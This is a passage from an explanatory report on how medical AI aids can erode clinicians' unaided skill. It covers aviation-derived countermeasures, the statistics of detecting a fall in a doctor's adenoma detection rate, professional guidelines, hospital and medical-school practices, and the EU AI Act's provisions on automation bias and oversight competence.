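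Ong and colleagues describe a similar routine in aircraft, where pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination at intervals and compare them with the flight plan. The advice for surgeons is based more on geometry and known failures than on trials. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning surgeons on a simulator to fixed or optional checks, then letting the registration drift and counting how many surgeons in each group notice.

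### What the tests measured

Most of these measures have some experimental support, but usually for how people behave while an aid is on.

| Measure | What a test found | Evidence on later unaided performance |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | People followed fewer wrong suggestions about meals | No learning in a short nutrition experiment |
| Overlay on demand | People with it missed a clip about as often as with a permanent mesh | No known test |
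| Displayed uncertainty | Pilots handled icing better | No known test |
| Scheduled unaided work | People noticed more automation failures after a manual spell | Colonoscopists alternated, with conflicting results and no comparison of quotas |
| Simulated failures | People checked an aid's advice more | No known test |
| Landmark checks | Supported mainly by geometry and incident reports | No known test |

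The argument for minimum practice, surprise breaks and regular failure drills in medicine rests largely on an analogy with aviation, which has some support. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. But the pilots had not been randomly assigned to their routes, and the study did not test whether a practice quota would have eliminated the difference.

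Differences between medicine and aviation also affect these remedies. Ong and colleagues note that an automatic landing system has stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond them. A network that labels tissue seldom has such clear limits. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step until they do, but surgeons can do the same only if their system has a simpler mode. Patients also vary far more than aircraft of the same type, so a simulator that prepares a pilot well may prepare a surgeon only for textbook cases. Ong and colleagues treat aviation as a source of principles rather than a blueprint.

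### Why a decline is hard to see

A hospital that can't prove a countermeasure works might hope to watch for trouble and act if it appears. With ordinary clinical results, this takes a very long time. The number of examinations needed in each of two periods is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the ADRs in the earlier and later periods. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 28% to 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036, or about 813 examinations in each period.

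The Polish doctors each did an average of 34 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in about three months. At that pace, one doctor would need six years to reach 813, and another six to do as many for the comparison period. With one year of unaided work, or about 136 examinations, in each period, the chance of detecting the fall is only 21%. For an 80% chance, the doctor's ADR would have to drop to about 14%, half of what it was.

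Testing many doctors separately leads to false alarms. If a unit tests 19 doctors and none has changed, there is still a 38% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant fall. Combining their results gives a large enough sample, since 19 doctors working at the Polish pace would reach 813 in less than four months. But a combined rate can hide one doctor who has got much worse, and it also changes with the mix of patients.

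Counting every adenoma, instead of recording only whether the doctor found at least one, helps less than might be expected. If adenomas were scattered among patients at random, detecting the same decline would still take about 700 examinations in each period. In reality, some patients have many adenomas and most have none, and this extra variation raises the number of examinations needed.

Withdrawal time is more sensitive. If it varies between patients with a standard deviation of three minutes, 141 examinations in each period are enough to detect a one-minute drop, so a year's unaided work would be almost enough. However, a doctor can inspect slowly and still miss polyps, so withdrawal time measures effort rather than skill.

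For perceptual skill, a fixed set of recorded clips would be better still, because the patients stay the same. Suppose a doctor finds the polyp in 80 of 100 difficult clips one year and in 70 of the same clips the next. The second time, they miss 12 polyps they had found before and find two they had missed. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. With ten-second clips, the test takes about 17 minutes. If the hospital used different clips each year, it would need about 290 in each test to detect the same 10-point loss reliably. However, if clips are reused, a doctor who remembers some of them will score higher than their skill warrants.

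Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often clinicians and AI agree. Rising agreement could mean that clinicians have stopped thinking, that they have learned from the aid or that an update has improved the software. Agreement would be far easier to interpret on cases where the software is known to be wrong, which could be created by planting errors. England already does something similar for people who grade eye photographs in diabetic screening. Ong and colleagues mention the UK programme as one of the few that regularly test staff on their own accuracy, and note that most doctors face no such test after their specialty exams.

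### What professional bodies and hospitals ask for

In their 2026 white paper for SAGES, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, Hashimoto and colleagues concentrate on managing the software and certifying its users. They recommend that hospitals consider credentialing users for particular AI tools, based on training in each tool's known failures and proper uses. They also want someone to oversee daily use, much as a clinical pharmacist monitors how doctors prescribe.

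The white paper names deskilling as a danger but doesn't ask for unaided practice or tests of unaided skill. This leaves a gap in its scheme, because it expects the surgeon to recognise bad advice and override it. A surgeon can pass a course on how an overlay fails and still be unable to find the ureter without it. The white paper also says that surgeons should be ready to tell patients how care might differ without AI, which they could do honestly only if somebody had measured their results without it.

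The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy listed deskilling and over-reliance among the possible risks of AI in a 2019 guideline. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against CADe, and a panel writing in the *BMJ* suggested not using it routinely. These guidelines mainly address whether the software benefits patients enough to justify its use, and they do not specify how much unaided practice doctors who use it should do.

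Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adding their own safeguards in late 2026 to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). At the meeting that Tanner covered, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that part of the job is deciding "what are the skills that we need to retain".

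Medical schools have more concrete practices. AAMCNews describes a lecturer at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and a University of Georgia professor whose guidance tells students to use their brains first and AI second. Vaishya and Vaish want to require periodic "AI-off" assessments and cases in which the AI's advice conflicts with an expert's. Wachter suggests designing AI tools to occasionally quiz or coach their users instead of answering. All of these could produce the unaided scores that are now missing if schools and hospitals kept the results and compared them from year to year.

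### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its results, and stop it.

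Most AI medical devices will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because an outside body must assess them before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, manufacturers' associations lobbied to leave such devices to the existing medical device rules, but the 2026 amendment did not do so. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date.

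Manufacturers may never face these duties in full. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Parliament was due to vote on the revision of the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

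If Article 14 does apply, making users aware of automation bias may be a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act puts the duty on suppliers and deals poorly with the design and working conditions that cause it. A manufacturer can warn about over-reliance but does not control how many scans a hospital assigns a radiologist each morning.

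Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require organisations to preserve unaided skill. Article 26 comes closer, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A regulator could read "competence" as including the ability to judge the image without the software, and could ask a hospital for evidence of it. Yearly scores on a set of unmarked clips would provide that evidence, but a certificate from a course on the software would not.
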